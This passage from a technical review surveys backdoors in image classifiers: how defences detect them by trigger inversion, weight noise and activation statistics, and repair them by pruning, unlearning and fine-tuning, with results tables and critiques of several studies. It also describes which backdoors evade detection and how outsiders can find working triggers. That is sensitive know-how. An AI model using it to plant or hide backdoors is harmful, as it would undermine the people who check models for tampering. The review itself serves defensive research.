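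A large weight alone doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because the neuron might respond to a real feature, such as wings. So the method looks for an input pattern that excites the suspicious neuron and checks whether that pattern works as a trigger. *ABS* reports a detection rate above 90% in most cases with only one clean image per class, and much better results than Neural Cleanse, which needs more images.

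Wang and colleagues' measurements help explain why a few neurons can reveal a backdoor. They ranked the penultimate-layer neurons by how much the trigger changed their activations, and found that the trigger still worked when they kept only the top 1% and set the rest to zero. However, stimulating one neuron at a time could miss a backdoor that depends on many neurons, each with a small effect.

### Adding noise to the weights

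*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) slightly changes the network's weights to make it misclassify clean images, then checks which class the network most often assigns them to. This avoids searching each class separately.

The first step is to multiply each weight w by 1 + δ, using the values of δ that most increase the loss on clean images. On CIFAR-10, δ is at most 0.3, so a weight of 2 can rise to 2.6. In a clean network, the resulting errors are spread across the classes. In a backdoored network, the changes can switch on the channel for the white square without a square present, and the network then labels many of the misclassified images "airplane".

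This test alone gave inconsistent results, so the researchers added a mask over the activations that feed the final layer. They write g(x) for these activations and f_L for the final layer, and look for the mask that minimises

L(f_L(g(x) ⊙ m), y) − L(f_L(g(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y) + λ × ‖m‖₁

where y is the correct label. The activations that the mask keeps should be enough to classify the image correctly, while the rest should give the wrong answer. The defender then keeps only the rest, adds the noise to the weights, and flags the model if most predictions go to one class.

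Xu and colleagues trained 20 models on CIFAR-10 for each combination of attack and architecture, using three architectures. The table gives the number of models flagged out of the 60 for each attack. BTI-DBF is an earlier method that also masks activations, and the table uses a version that Xu and colleagues improved. The IAD attack uses a different trigger for each image.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | BTI-DBF, improved | BAN |
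|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| BadNets | 56 | 53 | 59 |
| Blend | 59 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 48 | 59 |
| IAD | 0 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 50 | 58 |

BAN classified 97.2% of the models correctly, compared with 86.4% for BTI-DBF and 60.6% for Neural Cleanse. Its lead over BTI-DBF is 10.8 points, although the paper's abstract gives 9.99%. BAN was also faster than BTI-DBF. On ResNet-18, it took 56 seconds per CIFAR-10 model instead of 77, and on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it took 19 minutes instead of 97.

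BAN and Neural Cleanse perform about equally on fixed triggers. Of the 120 models with BadNets or Blend backdoors, Neural Cleanse flagged 115 and BAN flagged 114. BAN's advantage comes from triggers that warp the image, reduce its colours or differ from image to image. For a small patch, Neural Cleanse, which dates from 2019, remains a strong test when the defender has enough compute to search every class.

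The comparison with other methods also depends on their settings. With its default settings, Unicorn, which searches for several kinds of trigger, flagged every clean model. After Xu and colleagues adjusted it, it still flagged 20 of the 60.

Newer work aims to make detection faster and less dependent on clean data. *BARBIE* (2025) uses the separation between clean and triggered images in the network's activations, and *DeBackdoor* (2025) is designed for defenders with limited data. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) cites *BARBIE*, and *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) cites *DeBackdoor*.

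### Are patch features weak or strong?

Xu and colleagues conclude that patches produce less prominent features inside the network than attacks such as WaNet. In their 2026 footprint study, Tajalli and colleagues instead rate the footprint of patch and blended triggers as high in both activations and weights. Xiaoyun Xu and Stjepan Picek worked on both papers. The table compares some of the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

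| Measure | BadNets | WaNet | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAN: loss on the activations outside the mask | 0.26 | 2.34 | 2.80 |
| Footprint study: trigger-activated change | 3.90 | 10.7 | 8.50 |
| Footprint study: silhouette score | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Footprint study: TUP | 16.2 | 9.3 | 21.0 |

BAN computes its loss on clean images. The loss is high if the final layer gives the wrong answer when it uses only the activations outside the mask. The silhouette score requires triggered images and measures how clearly they separate from clean ones. A white square can activate a channel that is inactive on clean images, so the triggered images form a distinct group while BAN's loss stays low.

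At a 5% poisoning rate, BadNets also had the lowest trigger-activated change of the three attacks on all four datasets in the footprint study. This measure reverses the order of the other two attacks. TUP, which corrects for the trigger's effect on a clean model, ranks BadNets above WaNet. So a patch can cause a smaller change than warping does, but one that is more specific to the backdoor.

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer a conjecture about why less visible triggers stand out more inside the network: these triggers change the image less, so the network needs more influential features to respond to them. The experiments do not isolate this effect from the other differences between the attacks.

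BAN's loss is also a doubtful measure of prominence. Its mask has 8,192 values, and for WaNet the mask's norm was 7,401, so little remained outside it. WaNet's loss of 2.34 is close to ln 10, or 2.30, which is the loss of a network that has no useful information and gives each of ten classes a 10% probability. For BadNets, the norm was only 2,259, so most of the activations remained outside the mask and were enough to classify the images.

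The researchers raise this objection about BadNets. When they removed the penalty on the mask's size, the mask filled up and the loss rose to 2.17, which they attribute to the lack of remaining activations rather than to the backdoor. The same explanation could apply to WaNet and IAD. BppAttack's loss of 2.80 is better evidence of a strong backdoor feature, because a loss well above 2.30 means the network is confidently wrong.

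Small changes in λ can also have a large effect. In one example, raising λ from 0.7 to 0.8 reduced the mask's norm from 7,898 to 597 and the loss from 2.24 to 0.23. The researchers used 0.75.

The loss also varies with the poisoning rate. For BadNets, it was 0.35 at 5% in another run, 2.06 at 10% and 4.27 at 50%. In *BAN*, Xu and colleagues used 5% for BadNets but the default settings for WaNet, IAD and BppAttack, so the rates may have differed. Their results show that one masking method has trouble isolating patch features at low poisoning rates, but not that patches generally leave weaker traces.

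### Small triggers in clean models

A clean model can also have a class that is easy to reach with a small pattern. Tao and colleagues give the example of a person who wears the same unusual glasses in every training photograph. The network may learn to identify that person by the glasses, even though nobody poisoned the data.

Other natural triggers have no obvious meaning. In a clean ImageNet network, Tao and colleagues found a pattern of 822 pixels, or 1.6% of the image, that made the network classify 70% of loggerhead turtle images as kangaroos. On CIFAR-10, a 39-pixel pattern caused 83% of airplane images to be classified as dogs. Each pattern only had to work on images from one class, which is easier than working on images from every class.

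A better search finds smaller patterns in clean models as well as in backdoored ones, so a small pattern is evidence of poisoning only if it is much smaller than the patterns for other classes. Even then, the class may be easier to reach than the rest. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation from Purdue University, proposes comparing the features behind a recovered trigger with the features that naturally distinguish the classes. A trigger that arises without poisoning is still a weakness that an attacker could exploit, so a flagged class deserves attention either way.

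### Triggers and backdoors that evade the search

Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on every image. IAD has no such pattern, and Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 60 models with an IAD backdoor.

A backdoor that works only on images from some classes is also harder to find, because the smallest pattern that works on all images may be much larger than the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target classes separately. For 43 traffic signs, this requires 1,806 searches instead of 43. For 1,283 people, it requires about 1.6 million, which would take around 278 days at 14.6 seconds each.

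The outlier test also fails if the attacker targets too many classes. In the ten-class example, if the last five classes all have a mask norm of 12, the median falls to 33.5 and the median absolute deviation rises to 21.5, so each target class has an anomaly index of only 0.67. On traffic signs, detection became difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The search still recovered the correct triggers, so a person looking at the patterns could have noticed them. If several triggers lead to the same class, one search is likely to find only one of them.

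*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) states that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds, which covered a range of tasks and triggers. The report lists weaknesses including the amount of computation required, the assumption that the trigger is small and consistent, and difficulty with several triggers for one class. Trigger inversion could thus find many of the programme's backdoors, but a negative result doesn't show that a model is clean.

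### Recovered patterns that differ from the original

A search can identify the right class without recovering the attacker's trigger. In Wang and colleagues' BadNets models, the recovered patterns were in the right place and usually slightly smaller than the originals. On traffic signs, the mask norm was 14.7 for the recovered pattern and 16 for the original. In the two networks from Liu and colleagues' attack, the recovered patterns looked different from the originals, were in different places and had much smaller norms (in one case, 311 compared with 3,481).

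Wang and colleagues compared the recovered and original triggers by averaging the activations of the 1% of penultimate-layer neurons most relevant to the backdoor. On traffic signs, the average was 43 for clean images, 270 with the recovered trigger and 304 with the original. In one of Liu and colleagues' networks, the corresponding averages were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1, so the recovered trigger activated these neurons much less than the original did.

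A poor reconstruction limits what a defender can do with the recovered pattern. Wang and colleagues built a filter that rejects images with activations like those the pattern produces. At a 5% false alarm rate, it missed less than 2% of triggered images in the BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the other two networks. *REFINE* (2025) similarly reports that, on CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets patch well, but its pattern for a blended trigger was very different from the original and cleaned triggered images poorly. A poor reconstruction can also weaken defences that retrain the network to ignore the recovered trigger.

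### Outsiders can find working triggers

A backdoor may respond to many patterns that the attacker never used. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) asked whether someone with only the classifier and some test images could find a trigger that works. They first made the classifier less sensitive to tiny changes, then altered test images until it mislabelled them. With backdoored classifiers, the altered images often contained conspicuous patches of colour. A person chose one of these patches and used it, or its main colour, as a new trigger.

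On a five-class ImageNet classifier with a BadNets backdoor, the best new patch succeeded 89.2% of the time and the attacker's own trigger 72.6%. New patches also outperformed the original triggers on classifiers with two kinds of clean-label backdoor. The comparison somewhat favours the new patches, because the researchers could try several and report the best. The BadNets classifier also came from retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network, and a network trained from scratch might respond to fewer alternative triggers.

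Patches made in the same way caused few errors in clean classifiers, so the patches for poisoned classifiers were exploiting the backdoor and not a weakness of all networks. A small user study supports this. Fifteen people with basic knowledge of machine learning, in three groups of five, judged whether classifiers from TrojAI were poisoned. Those who used Sun and colleagues' method were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw ordinary adversarial examples and 52% for those who saw maps of the pixels that mattered most. The first group's patches succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones.

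The method works only for patches, and the TrojAI models in the user study had the simplest triggers in the programme. Within those limits, anyone with access to the model, not just the attacker, may be able to exploit the backdoor, and a defender can show that it exists without recovering the original trigger.

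## Removing the backdoor from a trained model

A developer who finds a backdoor can discard the model and train a new one on clean data. Someone who downloaded the model may have neither the data nor the computing power for this, and can try to repair the network instead. A successful repair brings the attack success rate close to zero and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. The defender usually doesn't know the trigger and has only a small set of clean images, often 1% to 5% of the size of the training set.

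### Pruning neurons that clean images do not use

Pruning a neuron or channel means fixing its output at zero. Engineers developed pruning to make networks smaller, because many networks work almost as well without a large share of their neurons. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) used it against backdoors. *BadNets* had reported that some neurons were active only when the sticker was present. These neurons are idle on clean images, so a defender can look for them without having the trigger.

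The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer. They then prune the channels one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images falls below a limit they set in advance.

At first, pruning changes nothing, because the least active channels respond to neither clean nor triggered images. It then removes channels that respond only to the trigger, and the attack success rate drops while clean accuracy holds. After that, it starts to remove channels needed to classify clean images.

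The researchers tried this on networks for faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The attack success rate dropped sharply only after they pruned between 68% and 82% of the channels. When they stopped at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, the rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign attack counts any wrong label as a success, which makes it harder to defend against.

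Pruning works here because the backdoor uses its own neurons, but an attacker who controls training can make clean and triggered images activate the same ones. When the researchers built a face network like this, pruning had reduced its accuracy on clean images to below 23% by the time the attack success rate fell.

They therefore added fine-tuning, which continues training in small steps on clean images, and called the combination fine-pruning. The table gives the attack success rates.

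| Network | Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Faces | shares neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | shares neurons | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | shares neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and the fine-tuning took a few minutes.

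The weight formula for the final layer shows why fine-tuning alone can fail. Each clean image changes a weight in proportion to the activation a. If the white square's channel outputs 0 on every clean image, fine-tuning doesn't change the weight for "airplane" that the channel gained from the poisoned images. Pruning removes such channels, and fine-tuning can then change the weights of channels that clean images also activate.

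This explanation doesn't fit every result. Fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary backdoor from the face network, so either its backdoor neurons were at least slightly active on clean images or changes elsewhere in the network disrupted the response to the trigger.

### Looking for the trigger's effect on a channel

A neuron that is idle on clean images may have nothing to do with a backdoor. In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) looked instead for unusually strong responses. They trained AlexNet on German traffic signs with a small square as the trigger, and measured each channel's activation map by its sum, the square root of its sum of squares, and its largest value. The trigger raised the largest value the most.

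This makes sense for a small patch. Suppose a map has 36 positions, each with a value of 1, and the patch adds 10 to one of them. The sum rises from 36 to 46, an increase of 28%, while the largest value rises from 1 to 11.

The researchers pruned channels whose largest activation exceeded a threshold, which they lowered step by step. The attack success rate fell from 81.6% to 48.4%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Further pruning lowered the attack success rate only to 43.0% and reduced clean accuracy by another 3.8 points. Pruning by this criterion therefore removed some of the channels responsible, but the trigger still worked almost half the time.

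Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, compare whole distributions of pre-activations, the sums that neurons compute before the non-linear function. In most channels, the pre-activations of many images roughly follow a normal distribution, even if some of the images carry the trigger. In a backdoor channel, the pre-activations of clean and poisoned images form two separate humps.

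If the defender still has the poisoned training set, they can detect the two humps by their entropy. They rescale each channel's pre-activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and compute

h = −∫ p(z) ln p(z) dz

where p is the distribution of the rescaled values. Among all distributions with a variance of 1, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, about 1.42. Two humps give a lower value, so the defender prunes channels whose entropy is far below the average for their layer.

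A defender with only the model and some clean images can use batch normalisation instead. This is a standard step that rescales each channel, and for this purpose the network stores the mean μ_B and standard deviation σ_B that the channel had during training. If the training set contained poisoned images, they affected the stored values. The defender measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ on clean images and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

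D = ln(σ_B/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_B)²) / (2σ_B²) − ½

This is 0 when the stored and measured values agree. The defender prunes the channels with unusually high values.

For example, treat a channel as a single number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and suppose the trigger raises it by 10. If 10% of the training images are poisoned, the entropy is about 0.59. The stored mean is 1 and the stored variance is 10, which gives D = 0.75.

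Zheng and colleagues tested both methods with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%, and gave 500 clean images to the methods that need them. The table shows the attack success rates. The clean-label attack distorts images of the target class before adding a patch.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Largest activation | Entropy | Stored statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
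| BadNets | 100% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 100% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Blend | 99.6% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 99.8% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| WaNet | 99.7% | 9.4% | 1.0% | 99.7% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| IAD | 97.9% | 9.5% | 16.1% | 88.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Clean-label | 98.8% | 95.7% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 0.9% | 7.0% |

Both new methods reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. On Tiny-ImageNet, fine-pruning left the BadNets attack success rate at 99.5% and reduced clean accuracy from 61.4% to 35.4%, while the entropy method reduced the success rate to 0.9% and clean accuracy only to 60.7%. Comparing stored statistics took 0.4 seconds. Ten clean images were enough to remove some of the backdoors.

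However, a poisoning rate of 10% makes the two humps easy to see. At 0.3%, the entropy in the example above is 1.31, close to the normal value, and D falls from 0.75 to 0.016. A stronger response to the trigger could offset some of this drop, since Tajalli and colleagues found a larger trigger-activated change for BadNets at 0.3% than at 5%. But good results at 10% are weak evidence that these methods would find a backdoor implanted with 150 images.

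Results for the same defence also vary widely between studies. For fine-pruning against BadNets on CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues report a remaining attack success rate of 3%. Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, report 57%, and Iwahana and colleagues report 100%. The studies differ in the trigger, the number of clean images and the details of pruning, so a success rate from one study is weak evidence of how well the defence will work in other settings.

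### Why a concentrated backdoor is easier to prune

Suppose the trigger adds 6 to the score for "airplane", which otherwise trails the winning class by 4. If one channel supplies all 6, removing that channel disables the backdoor and has little other effect on the network. If 60 channels supply 0.1 each, the trigger keeps working until the defender has removed at least 20 of them. Those channels probably also help to classify clean images, and a rise of 0.1 is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

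In the networks they had examined with Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by how much the recovered trigger changed their activations, then pruned the most affected neurons first. In the penultimate layer of a traffic-sign network, the top 1% of neurons were enough to set off the backdoor, but the researchers had to prune almost 30% to disable it, which lowered clean accuracy by 5 points. Evidently, neurons outside the top 1% could also carry the trigger's effect.

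The effect of pruning depended heavily on the layer. Pruning at most 8% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer brought the attack success rate below 1% in all four BadNets models and reduced clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points. In a face network with only 160 neurons in its penultimate layer, pruning that layer reduced clean accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%.

How well pruning works also depends on how closely the recovered trigger matches the original. In a face recognition network backdoored with a trigger derived from neuron activations, removing 30% of the neurons cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who had only the recovered trigger would have thought the repair much more successful than it was.

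### Unlearning the trigger

The defender can teach the network to ignore the trigger instead of deleting neurons. In this method, called unlearning, they add the recovered pattern to clean images, keep the correct labels and continue training on these images.

Training the model on images that contain the trigger but have correct labels reverses the process that implanted the backdoor. By the same weight formula, an image of a frog with the white square and the label "frog" quickly lowers the square's weight for "airplane", because the backdoored network assigns "airplane" a probability close to 1 for that image.

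Wang and colleagues took 10% of the training data, added the recovered trigger to a fifth of those images and made one pass through them. (For one small face dataset, they used all the training data.) They compared this with unlearning the attacker's original trigger and with training on clean images alone. These are the attack success rates of the original trigger:

| Network | Before | Recovered trigger | Original trigger | Clean images only |
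|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, BadNets | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| Faces (1,283 people), BadNets | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0% | 95.1% |
| Faces (65 people), BadNets | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Faces, neuron-derived square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0% | 10.9% |
| Faces, neuron-derived watermark | 97.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Unlearning the recovered trigger lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.6 points, on traffic signs. For the BadNets models, unlearning worked nearly as well with the recovered trigger as with the original, while training on clean images alone hardly helped.

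The neuron-derived backdoors are a weaker test of unlearning. Unlearning with the recovered patterns worked well even though they looked unlike the originals, but training on clean images alone worked nearly as well. Wang and colleagues suggest that these backdoors are fragile because the attacker retrained the network around a few specific neurons.

Unlearning removes only the triggers the defender finds. In one experiment on a traffic-sign network with nine triggers for the same target class, a single round of search and unlearning removed only one. Three rounds brought every trigger's success rate below 5%.

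### Backdoors that return after pruning

Fine-tuning can also undo a repair. Iwahana and colleagues pruned neurons from a BadNets traffic-sign network, which reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.3%. They then fine-tuned the network on clean images to recover some accuracy, and the rate rose to 98.8%. On CIFAR-10, the rate rose from 37.7% after pruning to 100% after fine-tuning. This didn't happen on TinyImageNet, where all six attacks had success rates below 0.4% after fine-tuning.

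The researchers don't establish the cause. One possibility is that the trigger also affects some surviving neurons, and that fine-tuning strengthens them because the model also uses them to classify clean images.

Lin and colleagues designed a defence around this problem. They first make the network forget its normal task by training it to increase its loss on clean images. Then they add up how much the weights of each neuron k changed:

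NWC(k) = Σ |weight after forgetting − weight before|

The neurons that change most in this process also tend to change most when the network forgets poisoned images, so the defender can find likely backdoor neurons without the trigger. The method resets the most-changed weights in those neurons to zero. To keep the backdoor from returning, the fine-tuning that follows minimises

L + λ × ‖∇L‖

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The researchers added the second term because they had found larger gradients in backdoored networks than in clean ones.

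In their comparison, Iwahana and colleagues replaced this defence's special fine-tuning with the ordinary kind, because the special kind had sharply reduced accuracy in their tests. The modified defence left an average attack success rate of 47% on CIFAR-10, which does not measure how well the complete method works.

### Reconstructing the change in the activations

The best guide for removing a backdoor would be the trigger-activated change of each neuron, but computing this requires the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues estimate these changes for the penultimate layer using only clean images.

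Write a_i for the penultimate-layer activations of clean image i, and w_j for the final layer's weights for class j. For each class k, the defender looks for the smallest single change s that would make the network assign every clean image to that class:

minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j) · (a_i + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Each condition requires class k to score at least as high as class j on image i after the change. (The formula leaves out the constant in each class score.)

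With n images and C classes, there are n × (C − 1) conditions, but most are redundant. A change that is large enough for the image on which k trails j by the most is large enough for all the others. If m_j is that largest deficit, only C − 1 conditions remain:

(w_k − w_j) · s ≥ m_j for every other class j

This is a convex quadratic problem, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum, as a search for a trigger in pixels might. A solution is guaranteed to exist if there are more activations than conditions and no weight difference is a linear combination of the others. ResNet-18's 512 penultimate-layer activations are enough for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet.

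Take a network with two classes, "airplane" and "frog", and two neurons, one for wings and one for the white square. Suppose the worst frog trails by 10 on the "airplane" score. In a clean network, the weight difference might be (3, 0), so the smallest sufficient change is (3.33, 0), which has a length of 3.33. If poisoning has raised the square's weight difference to 4, the smallest change is

s = 10 × (3, 4) / (3² + 4²) = (1.2, 1.6)

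This solution has a length of only 2, and more of it falls on the square's neuron. The backdoor has made "airplane" easier to reach, and the solution shows which neuron is responsible.

To find the target class, the defender computes the length of s for every class, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. A class with an unusually negative result is suspect. In every backdoored model in the main tests, the target class had the lowest value.

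| Dataset | Lowest value, clean model | Target class, backdoored models | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −2.0 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −2.0 |
| TinyImageNet | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 | −3.5 |

The threshold depends on the dataset. The CIFAR-10 threshold would have falsely flagged the clean TinyImageNet model as backdoored. One clean model per dataset is also too few to estimate how often false alarms occur.

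The defender then fine-tunes the network with the change s_p for the suspect class p, minimising the average over the clean images of

L(f(x_i), y_i) + β × L(softmax(W(a_i + s_p) + b), y_i)

W and b are the final layer's weights and constants. The first term preserves normal accuracy. The second trains the network to give the correct label even when the activations shift as the trigger would shift them, and β sets the strength of this second term.

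The researchers tested six attacks on ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of 10%, with clean images equal to 5% of the training set. The table gives averages over the attacks.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 92.2% | 99.7% | 2.4% |
| GTSRB | 94.2% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 62.2% | 58.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |

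Iwahana and colleagues' method isn't the best on every dataset, although they present it as better than existing defences. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM, which fine-tunes towards weights that tolerate small changes, left an attack success rate of 2.0% and a clean accuracy of 92.9%. On GTSRB, SAU, which trains the network to resist adversarial examples, left a success rate of 0.1% and a clean accuracy of 92.9%. But the new method did well on all three datasets, whereas FT-SAM left an average success rate of 34% on GTSRB.

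Small patches were among the hardest triggers to remove. BadNets, which uses such a patch, still succeeded 10.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 6.8% on GTSRB. More clean data did not always help. On CIFAR-10, BadNets still succeeded 3.5% of the time with clean images equal to 1% of the training set, and 14.2% with 10%. On GTSRB, however, using only 1% reduced average clean accuracy to 70%.

Identifying the target class mainly protects clean accuracy. When the researchers instead used the change for a randomly chosen class at each training step, average attack success on TinyImageNet was still only 3.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 53.8%. The method also assumes only one target class.

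Tajalli and colleagues' footprint study found faint triggers with large effects inside the network. This casts doubt on one of the researchers' arguments for the method, that the trigger must change the activations only slightly because it changes the image only slightly. A direct comparison on CIFAR-10 gives better support, since the reconstructed changes correlated strongly with the true trigger-activated changes.

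### Other inputs that use the same backdoor

All these studies judge a repair by whether the attacker's trigger still works. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this test is not enough, because other inputs may produce the same change inside the network.

Subtracting the average penultimate-layer activations of clean images from those of the same images with the trigger gives the direction in which the trigger shifts the activations. In a test of this direction on a BadNets model, moving the activations of 100 clean images along it raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift.

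They then repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 models with two defences. The repair version of BAN fine-tunes the network while adding noise to its neurons, and neural attention distillation (NAD) trains the network to match the internal activation patterns of a clean one. After each repair, they tested the original trigger and other altered images that shift the activations in the same direction.

| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Other inputs after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Other inputs after NAD |
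|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| IAD | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Nearly all of these repairs succeeded by the usual measure, the success rate of the original trigger, which was mostly close to the 10% expected by chance. However, the other inputs still produced the target class 63% to 87% of the time. Unlearning had the same weakness even when the defender knew the exact trigger. For fixed triggers, it stopped the original from working, but other inputs often remained effective.

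It is uncertain how much of this is due to the backdoor. The researchers report that the original triggers work only at chance level on clean networks, but they don't report how often the other inputs work on them. Those inputs are altered separately for each image, and adversarial examples of that kind can fool clean networks. Before any repair, ordinary adversarial examples aimed at the target class also succeeded more than 96% of the time on the CIFAR-10 models with BadNets, Blend and WaNet backdoors.

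Abad and colleagues answer that their inputs follow the backdoor's direction, whereas an ordinary adversarial example might imitate real features of the target class. But the two may overlap, because both have to raise the same class score. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter used a better control by also testing their new patches on clean classifiers, but they had not first repaired the poisoned ones.

Abad and colleagues propose that defences should remove the network's response to the whole backdoor region, the set of activations that the trigger leads to, and not only its response to one pattern of pixels. Iwahana and colleagues' fine-tuning comes close to this because it trains the network to give correct labels after a shift in the activations, but they tested it only with the original triggers. BAN also works on internal features, and it left the other inputs effective, so moving the defence from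 pixels to activations is not enough by itself.

### How to test a repair

The original trigger must have a low success rate after a successful repair, but a good test would also try other inputs that shift the activations in the same direction. It would compare their success rates on the repaired network and on a clean network, trained in the same way but without poisoned data. If these inputs succeed 80% of the time on the repaired network and 75% on the clean one, little of that success is evidence of a remaining backdoor. If they succeed 80% of the time on the repaired network but only 15% on the clean one, the repair has probably left most of the backdoor in place.

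The inputs must be equally strong in both tests. The researchers should search for them again after the repair, since an input found on the old network might fail simply because the weights have changed.

The test should also include further fine-tuning on clean images, because users often fine-tune a model on their own data, which can restore a backdoor that pruning had disabled.
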